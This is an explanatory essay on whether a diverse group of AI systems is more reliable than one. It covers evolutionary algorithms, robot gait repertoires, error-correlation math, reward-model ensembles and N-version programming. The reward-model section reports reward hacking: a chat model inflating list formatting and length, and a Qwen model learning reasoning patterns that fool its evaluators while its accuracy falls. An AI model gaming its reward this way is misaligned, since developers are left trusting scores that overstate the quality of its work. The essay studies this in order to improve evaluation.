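When a single peak moves, even a uniform population is only about ten bits from its new position, and mutation soon gets it there. A switch in which peak is higher is much harder to follow, because a string on the lowered peak still scores 80 and a mutant can beat it on the other peak only by flipping more than 80 bits at once. Crowding, sharing and clearing worked after a switch because their populations already had members near both peaks. The island model failed because each migration lowered diversity and the population ended up on one peak.

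Hughes then combined clearing with a ban on duplicates. In a test with two moving peaks of heights 100 and 90, this was the only method that kept members near both. But the same peak was always taller, so the second group was never needed, and the method averaged 91.0 compared with 95.6 for the basic algorithm. These results come from one set of mutation and crossover rates, and Hughes found that a higher mutation rate let more runs reach both peaks.

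Storing many behaviours in advance is another way to have a suitable one ready. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), Cully, Clune and colleagues used MAP-Elites to collect about 13,000 gaits for a simulated six-legged robot. The algorithm's six-dimensional grid sorted gaits by the share of time each leg touched the ground, so the repertoire included gaits that hardly used a particular leg.

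After the researchers damaged the real robot, it tried the gait with the highest predicted speed, measured the result and adjusted its predictions for similar gaits. It repeated this until a tested gait was nearly as fast as the best remaining prediction. This usually took less than two minutes, and the robot didn't need to find out what had broken. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) extended the approach so that a robot could keep learning as it walked toward a goal, without returning to its starting point after each trial.

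Both methods depend on quick feedback. A robot that couldn't measure its own speed would have no way to choose among 13,000 gaits.

### How much averaging helps

For the second claim, suppose n systems each estimate the same quantity. Their errors have variance s², and the correlation between any two systems' errors is r. The variance of the average error is

rs² + (1 − r)s²/n

Adding systems shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. The table sets s² to one.

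| Systems | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.901 |

If the correlation between any two systems' errors is 0.5, averaging five systems cuts the variance of the error by 40%, and adding 95 more cuts it by less than another 10% of the original variance. However many systems are added, the variance never falls below that of averaging two independent ones.

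Developers rely on this kind of averaging when they train language models with reward models, networks that learn from people's preferences how to score answers. A language model can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes, a problem researchers call reward hacking. An ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models, should be harder to exploit if those models make different mistakes.

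In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times. The resulting 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. The researchers then used reward models to pick the best of several summaries, and used a larger reward model to measure how often the chosen summary beat one from the original language model. The win rate was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with five from the same pretraining run, and 90% with five from separate runs.

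Separate pretraining therefore more than doubled the gain from an ensemble. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it might share some errors, but PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data, also rated the ensembles higher.

However, all the members shared some mistakes. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat model against an ensemble, the share of its answers in list form rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Every member scored these features too highly, so the average score was too high as well.

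Mixing models from different developers does not necessarily solve this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a small Qwen model learned to solve school mathematics problems without access to the answers. Four evaluators (the model itself, a Llama model, a Mistral model and SmolLM3) assessed each solution, and the reward was their average confidence that it was correct. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising, because the model found stock patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

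In a separate run with only one evaluator, the researchers showed it the true answer for 1% of the problems. This largely prevented the collapse and was more effective than adding three evaluators.

### Why agreement can hide an error

Disagreement among evaluators can warn developers only about errors the evaluators don't share. If five judges all give an answer 8 points, it may deserve 8, or it may deserve 6 and all five overrated it by 2. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that nothing calculated from the judges' scores alone can distinguish these cases. Developers need outside evidence of quality, such as the result of a program that checks the answer.

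Searching through many answers makes shared errors more harmful, because the answer with the highest score is probably overrated, like the survivor in a MAP-Elites cell when measurements are noisy. If a search considers K answers and v is the variance of the average error, Afrin and Shihab show that, for normally distributed errors centred on zero, the expected overrating of the winner is at most

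√(2v ln K)

With 32 answers and one judge with variance one, the limit is 2.6 points. Using five judges with a correlation of r = 0.5 lowers it to 2.0, but with 1,000 answers the limit for those five judges rises to 2.9. Searching through more answers can therefore cancel the benefit of adding four judges.

They also used five real judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Averaging all five judges' scores picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 5.8. The averaged score also overrated the chosen answers less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly picked more correct answers than the plain average. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the gain may differ in size for stronger models.

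*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains theoretically why ensembles help. If an approximate reward is close to the true reward, improvements in the approximate reward carry over to the true one. But averaging the ensemble members' rewards can bring the approximation closer to the true reward only by cancelling errors that the members don't share.

### Independently written software

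The third claim concerns joint failure, where a small common cause can outweigh all the independent causes, as in the earlier example of five models. Engineers met this problem decades ago in N-version programming, in which separate teams each write their own version of a program and the versions vote on each output. The method works best if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, based on radar points and 15 mostly geometric conditions. Every version passed 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. Of these inputs, 1,255 caused more than one version to fail, far more than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

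In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million new inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. But at least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

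Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake. Two of the 15 conditions require the smallest circle that contains three points, but these programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. Writing the program in a different language does not correct this misunderstanding of geometry. Among 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

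Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and found that voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. However, one program failed 10,469 times, and without it the single-program average would have been 173. Most of the improvement therefore came from outvoting that program. Voting helped less against the common mistake, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

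In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader study, with 12 models, 224 programming problems and five languages. They kept only programs that passed three basic tests. Average reliability, the share of cases in which a program or group passed every remaining test, rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.91 for groups of five that voted.

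| Source of the programs | Share of the possible gain, three programs | Share of the possible gain, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 27% | 24% |
| At least two models | 44% | 44% |

The possible gain is how much voting would help if the programs failed independently. Using different programming languages helped a little, but using different prompts, including one that asked for unconventional solutions, made hardly any difference. Programs that failed in different ways could also share a single underlying error. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs contained the same reasoning error.

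Both studies calculate independence as if all inputs were equally hard, so some of the excess may come from differences in difficulty, as it does on benchmarks. The repeated mistakes in the code are better evidence of a shared weakness than the statistics are.

### Can training prevent joint failure?

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines whether a developer with one dataset can train k accurate models that rarely all fail on the same input. The answer depends on why a model fails on an input.

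Adding models doesn't help with an input if the training data contain nothing relevant to it. Suppose 1% of loan applicants belong to a group whose good credit shows up in an unusual way. A random sample of 100 applicants has a 37% chance of including nobody from the group, and every model trained on that sample may reject the group's members. With 500 applicants, the chance falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that for some problems, whatever the training method, the amount of data must grow in proportion to log(1/γ), where γ is the highest acceptable chance that all the models fail on such an input.

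If failures come from randomness in training, running the same method again can help. Let q be the chance that one run gets a particular input wrong, and suppose q is below one half. The proof also requires the method to be replicable, which means that two runs with the same random seed but different data samples make the same prediction for that input with probability at least 1 − ρ. In that case, for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of possible datasets, the chance that k runs with new seeds all fail is at most

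(2q + √ρ)^k

Consistency produces variety because, if the prediction hardly depends on the sample, any remaining errors must depend mostly on the seed. Each new seed is then another chance to get the input right. With q = 0.05, ρ = 0.01 and three runs, the limit is 0.8%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets.

However, the data required for replicability grow at least roughly as 1/ρ², a factor of 10,000 for ρ = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. Giving each model its own full-sized sample usually requires less data. Three models then need three times as much data as one, and the chance that all three fail is q³, or about 0.01% in this example.

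Splitting the data between models can be worthwhile even when no more can be collected. If some rule the models could learn is always right, training two models on separate halves of the data gives a better worst-case guarantee against both failing together than training one model on all the data gives against that model failing. The proof doesn't cover noisy data or cases where no rule the models could learn is perfect.

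A shared pretrained model can remove much of the robustness that diversity provides. Suppose one base model in ten has a flaw that makes every system fine-tuned from it fail on a certain input, while systems built on the other base models never fail on that input. Three systems built on the same base model will all fail with probability 10%, compared with 0.1% for three built on separately trained base models. Fine-tuning on separate data would not help in this example, because the flaw is already in the base model.

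### When one well-tested system is better

Increasing diversity can reduce accuracy. On a question with one right answer, two systems can disagree only if at least one is wrong, so two systems that are each 98% accurate disagree on at most 4% of questions. Developers who want more disagreement than that would have to accept more errors.

Based on nearly 600 ensembles, Abe (2023) reports in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* that encouraging disagreement often made ensembles of large neural networks worse, while discouraging it often did no harm. In a comparison of over 1,000 ensembles, using higher-capacity networks improved performance far more than mixing architectures or training methods did, even though the higher-capacity networks often disagreed less.

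The variance formula gives a way to weigh this trade-off. If five systems each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of r = 0.5, the variance of their average error is 0.6. Replacing them with a more varied group of five, with r = 0.2, helps only if each new system has a variance below 1.67. A single system with a variance of 0.5 would do better than the original five. Nogueira and colleagues found a similar case, in which programs from the best pair of models reached a reliability of 0.97, but the stronger model alone reached 0.98.

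More systems also need more testing and maintenance. If one system passes a thousand random tests, developers can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 0.3% of inputs. Dividing those tests evenly among five systems raises the limit to about 1.5% for each. If the five always decide by vote, developers can test the group as a unit, but they have to test it again whenever they change a member.

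Whether diversity makes a group of AI systems safer depends largely on how many failures it takes to cause harm. Suppose five systems each fail on 1% of inputs. If harm occurs only when all five fail, it helps for their failures to be independent. But if one failure is enough, as when any of five agents could leak the same password, five varied systems that fail independently have a 4.9% risk of harm. Five identical systems that always fail together have a 1% risk, the same as a single system.

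A single system is also the better choice when one candidate is clearly stronger than the rest, or when errors are likely to come from an ambiguous specification or missing data that all the candidates share. A group makes more sense when its members are about equally good, come from separate pretraining runs or data, and fail on different inputs, so that some can succeed where others fail. Before adopting a group, developers can compare it with its best member on the same new inputs.
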